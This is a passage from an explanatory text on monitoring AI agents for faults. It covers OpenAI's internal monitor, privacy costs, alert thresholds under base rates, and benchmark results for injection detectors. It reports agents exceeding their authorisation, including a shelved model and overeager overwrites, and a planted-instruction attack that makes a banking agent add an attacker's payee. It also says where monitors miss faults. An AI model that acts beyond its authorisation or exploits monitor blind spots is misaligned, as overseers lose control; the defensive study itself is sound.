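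OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports figures from March 2026 that cover five months and tens of millions of sessions. The monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to read each session within 30 minutes of its ending, including the reasoning and tool responses, and assigns a category and a severity level. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, which went to people for review. Many came from employees deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious cases such as coherent scheming.

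Even if the total was only ten million sessions, that is one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions. At that rate, the shop would get one such alert a day.

The figures can't show how many faults the monitor missed. Even if all 1,000 alerts were real faults, OpenAI couldn't tell from the count whether the monitor had found all of 1,000 faults or 10% of 10,000. Similarly, the absence of alerts at the highest level could mean that nothing that serious happened or that the monitor didn't recognise it.

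OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many cases its monitor misses. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but employees tend to report what is easy to notice. It also scored perfectly in a test with deliberate sabotage, but OpenAI describes that test as easier than real use in several respects. Less than 0.1% of traffic was unmonitored, but that could still be thousands of sessions, mostly from unusual setups where faults may be more or less common than elsewhere.

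The figures also describe the agents of early 2026. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) recounts that OpenAI later shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not stay well enough within its authorisation.

### When a machine reads everything

OpenAI argues that its design limits human review, because people see only the sessions that look problematic. There is a good case for this. A shop that had employees read random sessions to find faults would expose many more customers to its staff. An employee who read Martin's session might be curious about him or later recognise him in the street. A model poses neither risk, and it retains nothing about his hospital stay after the check unless other software stores it.

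European human rights law gives this view some support. In *Big Brother Watch v the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that the intrusion grows as the process moves from automated collection and filtering to an analyst examining the material. The case concerned mass interception by intelligence agencies, but the reasoning applies fairly well to a shop. However, the Court also held that the right to private life applies from the first stage.

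The GDPR leads to a similar result because its definition of processing includes automated operations. The shop needs a legal ground for the monitor's reading even if no person ever sees the text. It also has to explain why the monitor needs to read every message when a detector that uses metadata and typed fields reads none. People who know that software checks everything they write may write less freely. Tom has particular reason to be careful, because an alert about his session could reach his manager.

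A monitor model is also easy to repurpose, because its task is defined in a few lines of text. Somebody with access could replace "does this action serve the customer's request?" with "does the clerk complain about management?" and run the new question on the same traces within hours. A table of tool-call probabilities can't be used to answer that question. The shop should therefore treat the monitor's instructions as part of its stated purpose, keep every version and include them in any agreement with the works council.

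The promise that people will read few conversations also depends on the number of false alarms. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on conversations in which the agent refused a harmful request as soon as it should have. With most models, monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. A reviewer would have read the flagged conversations even though the agent had done nothing wrong.

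Having a language model read the record is less intrusive than having employees read it, but more intrusive than leaving it unread. A shop can justify using a model to find faults that its other detectors miss.

### Where the monitor runs

If the company that provides the agent's model also runs the monitor, no additional company receives the text. However, *SlotGuard* (2026) notes that providers may retain, log or cache transcripts even when they don't train models on them. To address this risk, the SlotGuard system replaces private values with placeholders before a transcript leaves the user's computer.

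An outside monitor receives private information even when it blocks the action. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may read internal prices but may send a customer only the public quotation. To check the e-mail, the monitor needs the instructions, the recipient, the content and its source. The monitoring company then has the internal prices, whether or not the agent sends the e-mail.

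Running the monitor locally avoids this. But *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) warns that local processing doesn't determine how the local software handles the text. The shop still has to turn off the model server's logs, clear its caches and block access to it from the internet.

A shop that can't afford to host a large model can rent protected hardware, which is called confidential computing. The processors encrypt the monitor's memory so the cloud company's staff can't simply read it, and the shop can verify which software is running before it sends any text. But in 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted secret keys from such processors with an inexpensive device attached to the memory. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the cloud company has.

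Luo and colleagues propose SealCall, in which software under the user's control turns the request, the proposed call and parts of the history into a list of numbers and encrypts it before sending it to the outside company. The company compares the encrypted list with examples of unsafe calls, and only the user can decrypt the result. With 256 numbers and 16 examples, this takes 0.176 seconds, or about 0.66 seconds with preparation. In all 760 measurements, the decision was the same as without encryption.

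SealCall compares numbers and doesn't run a language model on encrypted text. It was poor at judging permission. In 80 test scenarios, each with four cases that differed only in details such as the authorised recipient or purpose, it never got all four right. The hard part, turning text into numbers, also happens on the user's side. Comparing the unencrypted numbers there takes about 19 microseconds, so a shop that can turn text into numbers could buy the examples and make the comparison itself.

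### What the explanations reveal

The monitor's output can contain personal data too. AlignmentCheck's explanation of the harmless first step in the earlier example includes Dora's name and her website's address. If the shop stored such explanations for every step, it would have a second log full of names, even after it deleted the text of the trace.

As in the log itself, typed fields are much safer than free text. The model can record its verdict, the number of the faulty step and a cause from a short list. The shop can keep the free text only after an alert, when it may save a reviewer from reading the whole session. Telling the model to leave out names helps, but it isn't enough, because "the customer's father, in hospital until Thursday" identifies Martin to anyone who knows the family.

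### Cost and delay

AlignmentCheck took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds for the two steps in the example with Dora. The model judge in *Agent-Sentry* takes 1.2 seconds per call on two workstation graphics cards. Ruth would hardly notice a 1.2-second delay to her refund and another to her e-mail, but an agent that takes 300 steps would lose six minutes. OpenAI avoids this delay by reading sessions afterwards, but then the monitor can't stop an action.

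Long sessions also take a lot of computing if the monitor rereads everything before each judgement. After $n$ steps, it has read $n(n+1)/2$ steps' worth of text, which is 6 for Ruth's three calls and 1,275 for a session with 50, although caching can reduce the computing needed. Measurements by Fayyazi and colleagues imply that a monitor that reads the history and the agent's reasoning uses roughly ten times as much computing as the agent. This ratio is high partly because their agents were fairly small models.

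*AutoRAS* (2026), a study of how to design systems of agents, gives prices for reading whole traces. People labelled 100 traces of maths and quiz tasks for nine types of failure, and four models did the same. The last column applies the prices to the shop's 10,000 daily sessions:

| Monitor model | Agreement with people | Cost of 100 traces | Shop's cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2% | $0.17 | $17 |
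| GPT-4o-mini | 94.9% | $0.31 | $31 |
| Gemini-3-pro-preview | 96.6% | $3.62 | $362 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | $4.89 | $489 |

The most expensive model cost almost 29 times as much as the cheapest but did not perform meaningfully better. Easy cases may explain part of the high agreement, since a monitor can often agree by answering "no" if most traces lack most of the nine failures. The shop's traces may also be longer or shorter than these.

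An operator can save most of this money by using the monitor model only where a cheaper check finds something. Anthropic's classifier first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. Agent-Sentry's simpler checks leave only 3.1% of actions for its model judge, which reduces the average delay per session from 2.4 to 0.073 seconds. The shop could use the baseline and the typed fields for the first check, so the monitor model would read the text of only a small share of sessions. The monitor model would then miss any bad session that looks normal to the first check, such as the refund that Ruth didn't ask for. The shop could therefore send it every refund and every e-mail to a new address, even when the first check finds nothing, and leave the other text in unflagged sessions unread.

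## Setting the alert threshold when real faults are rare

Baselines and monitor models usually produce a score, and the shop has to decide how high the score must be before a person opens the session. A lower threshold catches more bad sessions, but staff also read more records of customers whose sessions were fine. The choice is harder than test results suggest, because a test usually contains a far larger share of bad sessions than real traffic does.

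### From recall to precision

Suppose the shop handles $N$ sessions and the prevalence is $\pi$, so there are $\pi N$ bad sessions and $(1-\pi)N$ good ones. A detector with recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$ raises $R\pi N$ true alerts and $F(1-\pi)N$ false ones. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and $N$ cancels out:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

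In the earlier test, the detector had a recall of 80%, a false-positive rate of 1% and a precision of 90%. At the shop's prevalence of 0.1%, it would raise 8 true alerts and about 100 false ones a day, so its precision would be 7%.

The same relation is easier to use as odds:

$$\frac{\text{true alerts}}{\text{false alerts}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{R}{F}$$

Before an alert, the odds that one of the shop's sessions is bad are 1 to 999. An alert multiplies these odds by $R/F$, which is 80 for this detector, raising them to about 1 to 12. For half the alerts to be right, $R/F$ must be 999. At 70% recall, this requires a false-positive rate of 0.07%, or seven false alerts a day.

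*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this argument to ordinary computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and gave a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. If it gave a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of looking at the low error rate and forgetting how rare the event is.

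Axelsson assumed that a security officer would tolerate at most 50% false alarms. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. The anomaly detectors he compared had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high for his network. The shop's task is easier because its bad sessions are 50 times more common than his intrusions. But a false alert at the shop also leads somebody to open the records of customers who had nothing to do with a fault, a harm he did not consider.

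A real shop would not know the prevalence of bad sessions. Complaints and reversed payments give only a lower limit, and random samples rarely contain a bad session. Some agents may also go wrong much less often than the shop's. If only one of the shop's sessions a day went wrong, the precision of the detector above would fall below 1%. The shop should therefore do the calculation for several values of prevalence.

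### What the published tests contain

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent traces, including those of TraceAegis, Agent-Sentry, Trajectory Guard, Skynet, TrajAD and LlamaFirewall. Bad examples made up between 16% and 86% of each test set that contained both good and bad examples. None of the evaluations varied this share, and six did not test on data from a second source. The audit was not a systematic review and may have missed some detectors. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring outside the audit, does report precision at a stated prevalence, using the formula above.

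Abbasi and colleagues ran several detectors on two benchmarks to measure what such tests don't show. One benchmark was *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), which contains 12,536 artificial sessions in e-mail, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. In one session, a bank customer asks about a loan. The agent looks up the fees, and the result includes a fake policy that an outside "security audit" address must check all applications. The agent then adds that address as a payee. The benchmark has 5,536 successful attacks like this one, 4,000 ordinary sessions, 1,500 failed attacks in which the agent notices the planted instruction and refuses, and 1,500 harmless sessions that resemble attacks.

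The other benchmark was AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which researchers had recorded real models doing office, travel, banking and chat tasks. The main comparison used 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 good ones.

Two of the detectors never saw the text. A logistic regression used counts of each tool and ten simple features, such as the length of the session. A sequence model also read the order of the tools. Abbasi and colleagues set each threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data, then applied it to new AgentDrift sessions. The last four rows apply the measured rates to the shop:

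| | Logistic regression | Sequence model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| Recall | 77.1% | 68.2% |
| False-positive rate | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Precision at 2% prevalence | 7.6% | 23.8% |
| Precision in the shop (0.1%) | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| True alerts a day | 8 | 7 |
| False alerts a day | 1,918 | 450 |
| People whose records false alerts would open, per day | 3,836 | 900 |

An alert from the logistic regression multiplies the odds of a fault by only four, despite the model's AUROC of 0.879. In the shop, staff would open about 250 sessions to find one fault. The sequence model's AUROC is only slightly higher, but it would raise 77% fewer false alerts and miss about one more bad session a day. The AUROC obscures this difference because it covers every threshold, including ones no shop would use, such as those that flag half of all sessions.

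The shop figures assume that both rates stay the same when attacks become rarer. This is reasonable if only the number of attacks changes, but the shop's sessions almost certainly differ from the test sessions in other ways, which makes the assumption less reasonable.

### Good sessions that look like attacks

A hard negative is a good session that resembles an attack. In an example from AgentDrift, a user asks the agent to summarise an e-mail thread and send the summary to colleagues. One e-mail in the thread contains a request to forward a document to the company's audit address, and the agent's summary mentions a $5,000 payment to a supplier. Both phrases are typical of attacks, but every address belongs to the user's own company and the agent does only what she asked. A hard negative at the shop might be a session in which Ruth asks the agent to send a copy of the refund confirmation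 to Martin, whose e-mail address is not on her account.

The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary good sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. In the tests that produced the table, 27% of the good sessions were hard negatives. If all the good sessions had been ordinary, precision at 2% prevalence would have been 11.7% instead of 7.6%, and if all had been hard negatives, it would have been 3.9%. With the same detector and threshold, the shop could get from about 1,180 to 3,870 false alerts a day, depending on its mix of good sessions. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that a precision figure means little without a description of the good sessions used to calculate it.

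The shop probably has a smaller share of hard negatives than the benchmark, but they are not spread evenly across customers. Customers whose cards have expired, who are moving house or who let a relative handle their orders will produce unusual sessions more often, so staff will also open their records more often.

A language model may not solve this problem. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain used one to screen their sessions, it misclassified the hard negatives too.

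Recall depends just as much on which attacks occur. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested their own simple logistic regression. It caught 88% of attacks in which the agent served the attacker until the end, 23% of those in which the agent continued its task and added one harmful step later, and 8% of those in which it followed the attacker briefly and then recovered. The overall recall of 55% applies to the shop only if its attacks have the same mix of these types.

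The shop also has to decide how to count failed attacks. If a delivery note contains a planted instruction and the agent ignores it, the session has not gone wrong, so an alert would be false by the definition used here. The shop would still want to know about the note, so it could count such cases separately and remove the planted text without opening the rest of the customer's session.

### When half the tools are new

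A detector trained on tool names has trouble when the agent gets new tools. Abbasi and colleagues measured this by hiding a growing share of the tool names during testing. They define tool coverage as the share of tool calls whose tool appeared in training.

| Tool coverage | Logistic regression with tool counts | Sequence model | Logistic regression without tool names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.879 | 0.936 | 0.830 |
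| 0% | 0.787 | 0.674 | 0.830 |

The sequence model has the highest AUROC when every tool is familiar, but the lowest when none are, and the simplest detector then has the highest. The ranking changes somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, so the more complex detectors have lost their advantage by the time about half of the tool calls involve new tools. An operator that picks the detector that does best in a test with familiar tools could therefore end up with the worst one next year if the agents are using new tools by then.

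Thresholds can also fail when an agent uses unfamiliar tools. The sequence model's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7% when it had seen none of the tools in training, which would give the shop about 7,360 false alerts a day instead of 450. The model represents every unfamiliar tool by the same set of numbers, which it never learned in training, and these numbers led it to classify most good sessions as attacks.

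Abbasi and colleagues hid one in five tool names while training the sequence model. Its false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage, and its AUROC with familiar tools did not drop. Its AUROC still fell to 0.794 when no tool was familiar.

A detector that reads text instead of tool names avoids the problem of untrained inputs, but its threshold can still fail in domains left out of training. Abbasi and colleagues also rebuilt a published detector that turns each step into an embedding. Its false-positive rate on AgentDrift was 0.1%. When they trained it without banking sessions and tested it on banking, its recall fell to 35%. When they left out medicine, coding or web browsing instead, it still caught attacks but raised 46 to 106 times as many false alarms as before.

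### Detectors on a second benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, where the detectors' AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The same kinds of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on some AgentDojo tasks and tested on others, so AgentDojo's difficulty does not explain the low scores.

The failure was most striking for detectors that read the text. One that counted words and pairs of words had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.996 on AgentDojo when it was trained and tested on the same collection. When it was trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.52, because it had learned how each collection was made.

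A single language model wrote all the sessions in AgentDrift, using separate instructions for each kind, and each kind has its own wording. For example, "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary sessions used for training but in only 5% of the attacked ones and none of the hard negatives, although the year has nothing to do with hijacking. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attackers' instructions occur in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no good run. They also occur in 95% of the runs in which the attack failed, so a detector that looks for them can detect an attempted attack but not whether it succeeded. In general, cues that an attacker can influence are unreliable.

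A near-perfect score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work on a shop's own traffic. This includes the high scores of some text-based detectors on RAS-Eval. However, Abbasi and colleagues compared only two benchmarks, which differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a hijack, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused the failure.

AlignmentCheck, Meta's monitor that checks whether each action serves the user's request, did much better. Without training on either benchmark, it achieved an AUROC on AgentDojo of 0.930 with the open model Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with the commercial model Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its check is closer to what the shop wants to know than any word count is. The scores may be slightly inflated because Meta had already tested the monitor's instructions on AgentDojo.

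But most of its alerts would still be false. AlignmentCheck normally flags a session if it objects to any single step. With that rule, the results were:

| Model and benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | False alerts a day in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% | 1,728 |
| Llama, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 2,208 |
| Claude, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% | 380 |
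| Claude, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 3,127 |

The 32% is uncertain because AgentDojo had only 392 good runs, and the 95% interval runs from 20% to 59%. Still, false alerts differ by a factor of eight between the two Claude rows, which used the same model and instructions, so an operator could not have predicted its own false-alert rate from either benchmark alone.

Chennabasappa and colleagues reported a better result from Meta's own test, with a false-positive rate of 2.5% using Llama 4 Maverick. If the shop had the same error rates per session, it would get about 8 true alerts and 250 false ones a day.

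### Working backwards from 50 reviews

The shop can instead start by deciding how many sessions its staff should open. Suppose it chooses 50 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take one person about four hours a day and involve opening the records of about 100 people.

If the detector catches seven of the day's ten bad sessions, 43 of the 50 daily reviews are left for false alerts. With 9,990 good sessions a day, the false-positive rate must not exceed 43/9,990, or about 0.4%. At that rate, about one alert in seven would point to a bad session. Even if the detector caught all ten, only one in five would, as long as staff still reviewed 50 alerts a day.

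The sequence model's false-alarm rate of 4.5% is about ten times too high. The shop could raise its threshold until only 0.4% of good sessions exceeded it, but the model would then catch fewer than seven bad ones. How many fewer depends on the scores of the bad sessions, which the shop can learn only from known faults.

A small test cannot show that a detector meets the limit. Abbasi and colleagues report that the word-counting detector flagged none of the 825 good AgentDrift sessions in its test, but that its true false-positive rate on such sessions could still be as high as 0.4%. That would use up nearly the whole budget. To confirm a rate below 0.1%, an operator needs about 3,000 good sessions without a false alarm.

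Operators should also check whether a published false-alarm rate is per action or per session. Anthropic reports that the complete version of its classifier for coding agents wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. That rate is per action, whereas the shop needs a rate that low per session. If the errors were independent, a session with three tool calls would have a 1.2% chance of at least one false alarm, and the shop would get about 120 such sessions a day. A session with 300 calls would have a 70% chance.

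Anthropic can accept this because a false alarm usually means only that the agent has to try again. The classifier blocks the action and gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. The software stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The shop could likewise block a refund to an unfamiliar account and let the agent offer a refund to the original card. If the agent accepts the block and finishes the task, no employee needs to open the session.

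### Choosing the threshold

Once the shop has fixed its alert budget, it can set the threshold from recent traffic without knowing which sessions were bad. It takes the scores for about 140,000 sessions from the last two weeks, none of which the detector trained on, and sets the threshold at the score that only 0.5% of them exceed. This gives 50 alerts a day on average. The few bad sessions in the traffic hardly affect the threshold, and the calculation uses only the scores, so nobody has to read the sessions.

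The period used to set the threshold should be long enough that chance has little effect on the alert rate. With two weeks of traffic, 700 sessions lie above the threshold, and chance alone would move the alert rate by only about 4%. If the period contained only 200 sessions in total, the threshold would depend on a single session. The period should also include a normal mix of weekdays, weekends and sales.

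This method sets the number of reviews but does not ensure that the right sessions are reviewed. Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled sessions to make a similar adjustment to detectors applied to an unfamiliar domain. The logistic regression's false-positive rate fell from between 50% and 72% to between 22% and 31%. But at an attack rate of 2%, the sequence model's recall dropped to between 12% and 27%, and although it raised an acceptable number of alerts, most were for the wrong sessions.

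The shop should run the detector silently for two weeks before anyone acts on its alerts. During that time, the software counts the alerts but sends none to staff, and the gateway does not save text because of them. The shop learns how much the daily count varies. If the average is 50 alerts a day, chance alone would produce counts from about 36 to 64 on most days, and real traffic will vary more.

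During the same two weeks, the shop can estimate recall by planting faults, such as a confirmation sent to a stranger, in sessions for invented customers. If the detector catches 20 of 30, the estimate is 67%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 49% to 81%. The shop can also check how the detector scored sessions that later led to complaints or reversed payments. These sessions involve real faults, but only the kind that customers notice.

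Someone has to decide which sessions count as bad, and people often disagree. In *PreAct-Bench*, people rated trajectories on a scale from 0 to 5, and their agreement averaged only 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The shop should write down what counts as a fault before it starts measuring. "The agent did something the customer did not ask for and would object to" is a usable definition, but "the agent behaved strangely" is not.

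If a test requires real sessions, the shop can limit whose sessions it uses. When Anthropic studied how its classifier performed in May and June 2026, it used flagged sessions only from accounts that had opted in to having their data used for training and analysis. This keeps everyone else's sessions out of the study, but customers who opt in may behave differently from those who don't.

Before lowering the threshold after the silent run to catch more faults, the shop should look at the additional alerts separately. Suppose 50 reviews a day find six faults and 100 reviews find seven. The average precision still looks tolerable at 7%, but in the second 50 reviews, reviewers open the records of 100 people to find one fault. That is hard to justify if the fault is a duplicate refund of €64, which the shop can reverse, but it may be justified if a customer's address was sent to a violent ex-partner.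 A shop can therefore set a lower threshold for sessions that send personal data to new recipients than for sessions that only involve small payments.

### Adding a stricter second check

The shop can reduce false alerts much further by passing flagged sessions to a second detector before any person sees them. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of malicious commands on ordinary computers, came to this conclusion after its detector produced far more false alarms than expected. It recommends that such detectors should not raise alerts outright, or should at least filter them, for example with a list of permitted commands. Making the detector itself stricter would have made it miss more attacks.

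Anthropic has published error rates for the two stages of its classifier:

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Real overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check removed about 95% of the false alarms and lost about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The sample included 10,000 harmless, real tool calls by Anthropic's employees but only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

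The shop could use the sequence model as a lightweight first check, because it needs only metadata. It would pass on about 457 sessions a day, 7 of them bad. If AlignmentCheck with Claude then performed as it did on AgentDojo, it would leave 6 true alerts and 17 false ones, so about one alert in four would be real and the total would be well within the budget. If it performed as it did on AgentDrift, there would still be 6 true alerts but 141 false ones, almost three times the budget.

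Both results optimistically assume that the two detectors make independent mistakes. When a customer's card has expired, the sequence model can flag a refund to a new account as unusual, and a monitor model without the expiry information can flag the same refund as unrequested. The shop should measure the two detectors together instead of multiplying their published rates.

With this combination, the monitor model would read the text of 457 sessions instead of 10,000, and in the better case staff would open 23. The first threshold should be generous and the second strict, because the second check cannot recover faults the first one misses. When Abbasi and colleagues repeated about 500 AlignmentCheck calls with each model, the verdict stayed the same in 97% of them, so the monitor may flag a session near the threshold in one run and pass it in the next.

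### Rechecking after a tool change

When the shop adds a tool, it should check the tool coverage for each kind of work. Suppose it introduces bank refunds and 200 sessions a day use them. Overall coverage stays above 99%, but in a session with an order lookup, a bank refund and an e-mail, only two of the three tools are familiar. The detector may flag nearly all 200 sessions, about four times the daily alert budget, and push the real faults out of the queue.

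Before release, the shop can run invented bank refunds through the detector and see how many it flags. If it flags too many, the shop can give bank refund sessions a separate threshold and send them straight to the monitor model until the detector has learned from enough of them. The shop should not raise the threshold for all sessions, since that would hide faults in ordinary refunds as well. It should repeat this check whenever it adopts a new agent model or monitor model.

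A threshold that worked last month can also drift without any deliberate change. Several signs suggest that it is in the wrong place:

- **The number of alerts jumps or drops overnight.** If traffic has stayed the same, a tool, a model or a data field has probably changed. A jump may also be a real attack on many sessions, so the shop should look at a few alerts before it raises the threshold.
- **Staff close almost every alert within seconds.** They may no longer believe the detector, and they will probably dismiss a real fault the same way.
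- **Complaints reveal bad sessions that scored just below the threshold.** A slightly lower threshold would have caught them. If they scored far below it, the detector cannot recognise that fault, and a lower threshold would only open more records.
- **Planted faults stop causing alerts.** The shop should repeat its test with invented customers every month, since falling recall is otherwise almost invisible.
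- **Most alerts concern one group.** If customers who write in Polish or one clerk's sessions fill the queue, the detector has probably learned that they are unusual and not that anything is wrong.
- **Weeks pass without a confirmed fault.** With ten bad sessions a day and a recall of 70%, even one such day would be very unlikely. Either the agent has improved a great deal or the alerts are about the wrong sessions.

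## Hiding identities while keeping the evidence

A limit of 50 reviews a day restricts how many sessions staff open in response to alerts. But engineers also read traces to repair faults, and suppliers ask for them when a tool breaks. Most of this work doesn't require knowing who the customer is. To find out why the agent fetched the wrong order, an engineer needs to know that the order belongs to someone other than the customer who asked, but not that the customer is Ruth. The shop can hide her name, but a careless method also hides the evidence that the order belongs to someone else.

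### Five ways to treat one line

Suppose Ruth asks about order 48213 and a faulty lookup returns an order that belongs to Paul Novak, another invented customer. One line of the trace holds the address of the customer who asked and the address of the order's owner. The shop can treat that line in five ways (the codes are invented):

| Treatment | What the log contains | Is the fault visible? | Who can identify Ruth from this line? |
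|---|---|---|---|
| None | asked: ruth.hale@example.com; owner: p.novak@example.com | Yes | Anyone who reads it |
| Deletion | asked: (empty); owner: (empty) | No | Nobody |
| Pattern-based redaction | asked: [EMAIL]; owner: [EMAIL] | No | Nobody, if the pattern caught every copy |
| Hashing | asked: 9c41e7…; owner: 2fb80a… | Yes | Anyone who can guess her address |
| Pseudonyms | asked: C-41; owner: C-87 | Yes | Whoever holds the key |
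| Comparison fact | order belongs to the customer who asked: no | Yes | Nobody |

Deletion suits details that no investigation needs, such as the courier's note. Here it removes the fault together with the names.

Pattern-based redaction searches text for strings shaped like e-mail addresses, phone numbers or card numbers and replaces them with a placeholder. Engineers usually write the patterns as regular expressions (regex). The method is useful for free text, where an address can appear anywhere. But it can replace two customers' details with the same placeholder, so a reader can't tell the customers apart. It also misses addresses in an unexpected form. For example, software often encodes data in base64, which uses only letters, digits and a few symbols. In base64, ruth.hale@example.com becomes "cnV0aC5oYWxlQGV4YW1wbGUuY29t", which is easy to decode but escapes a pattern that looks for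 an @ sign.

A hash, pseudonym or comparison fact preserves the difference between the two customers. The comparison fact reveals the least because it is a typed field, such as "address on file: yes", that holds only the result of the comparison.

Sobirey, Fischer-Hübner and Rannenberg (1997), in *Pseudonymous audit for privacy enhanced intrusion detection*, proposed using pseudonyms in the computer logs that programs search for intruders. Such a program has to detect that the same user opened four thousand files in one night, but it can do that with a code as well as with a name.

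### How to reverse a hash by guessing

Hashing an address with a function such as SHA-256 doesn't safely hide it, because the same address always produces the same hash. Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, but an attacker can hash each address on a list and look for 9c41e7… among the results. If the shop has 500,000 customers, this takes a laptop about a second. The attacker could use addresses leaked from another company, and an employee could use the shop's own customer table.

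An attacker can reverse the hash of a short number without a list of candidates, by hashing every possible number. There are only 100,000 five-digit order numbers, so hashing 48213 hides it only from someone glancing at the log. New York City made this mistake when it released records of 173 million taxi trips with hashed licence numbers. In 2014 the software engineer Vijay Pandurangan noticed that there were few enough possible numbers to hash them all within minutes, and he recovered the originals.

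Some systems mix a random value, called a salt, into each address before hashing it. This defeats tables of hashes that an attacker prepared in advance. But if the log stores the salt next to the hash, the attacker can still test one address after another.

The gateway combines each address with a secret key in a keyed hash (HMAC, a hash-based message authentication code) to produce a pseudonym. An attacker without the key can't test guesses at the address. If the key leaks, an attacker can recover addresses throughout the log by guessing.

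### Repairs and re-identification in 240 test runs

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, measured how well such methods hide customers' identities and how much evidence they preserve. They built three workflows with invented customers. One converts a file of records, one reconciles customers' totals in a database, and one combines transactions into a report. The main test had 240 runs, and 210 of them contained a planted fault, such as the wrong customer's records, changed amounts or an incomplete read.

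The researchers prepared the trace of every run under 15 export policies, or ways of treating a trace before sharing it. A diagnostic program read each version and could propose a change to the workflow's settings. Other software then applied the change, ran the workflow again and checked the output, so a diagnosis counted only if it led to the right result. A simulated attacker compared each version with a list of 32 possible customers.

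In one run, the workflow should have produced 64 records of customer A but produced 16 of customer B. Regex redaction replaced the customers' identities with two placeholders. The diagnostic program could not determine whether these referred to the same customer, so it changed nothing. The attacker still identified A because A's encoded e-mail address remained in a notification. When given comparison facts and pseudonyms instead, the program found the right repair, and A's identity stayed hidden.

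These are the results for eight of the policies:

| Export | Correct output (of 210 faults) | Customer uniquely identified (of 240) | Customer's identifier exposed (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 210 | 65 | 240 |
| Regex redaction | 140 | 225 | 163 |
| Removal of named fields | 140 | 221 | 226 |
| Scrubadub, a redaction tool | 210 | 153 | 240 |
| Presidio, a redaction tool | 184 | 202 | 235 |
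| Metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms, new for each run | 210 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty of the 210 faults did not damage the output, so a program that did nothing would have scored 20. Regex redaction reduced the number of correct outputs by 70. The losses were in all 60 cases with records from the wrong customer or a mixture of customers, and in 10 of the 30 cases with changed values.

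The attacker identified 225 customers after regex redaction but only 65 in the untreated traces, because an attempt succeeded only if the right customer alone had the highest score. An untreated trace often contains other customers' names too, which produces a tie. Redaction removed many of the competing names but left the right one in a form the patterns had missed. The last column is therefore a better measure for the untreated traces, all of which exposed the customer.

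The risk also depends heavily on the attacker's skill. A simpler attacker, who didn't recognise fragments of identifiers or spellings such as "ruth at example dot com", identified only 49 customers after regex redaction. A shop that tested its redaction against this attacker would have badly underestimated the risk.

Metadata alone were enough for 115 of the 120 structural faults, such as wrong settings and incomplete reads. An engineer can often repair such faults without any identities, even coded ones.

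Comparison facts did slightly worse in a second test. Xu and colleagues wrote another diagnostic program with a different method and tried it on 42 separate faults. It produced 42 correct outputs with pseudonyms, 39 with comparison facts, and 28 with either regex redaction or field removal. The researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate at most two lost repairs, so comparison facts, which lost three, narrowly failed.

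Two of the three failures occurred because the export left out the setting for the character that separates a file's columns. In the third, the facts correctly showed that the records belonged to the wrong customer. But the amounts also didn't add up, because they came from different customers' transactions, so the program looked for a second fault, found two equally good repairs and chose neither. With pseudonyms, it could detect that the two sets of transactions were different, so it ignored the sums.

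Three cases are too few to rank the two methods, but the reason for the failures applies more widely. Comparison facts cover only questions that somebody thought of in advance, whereas an engineer can use pseudonyms to ask new ones. The shop could share only facts for routine faults and add pseudonyms when the facts don't explain what happened.

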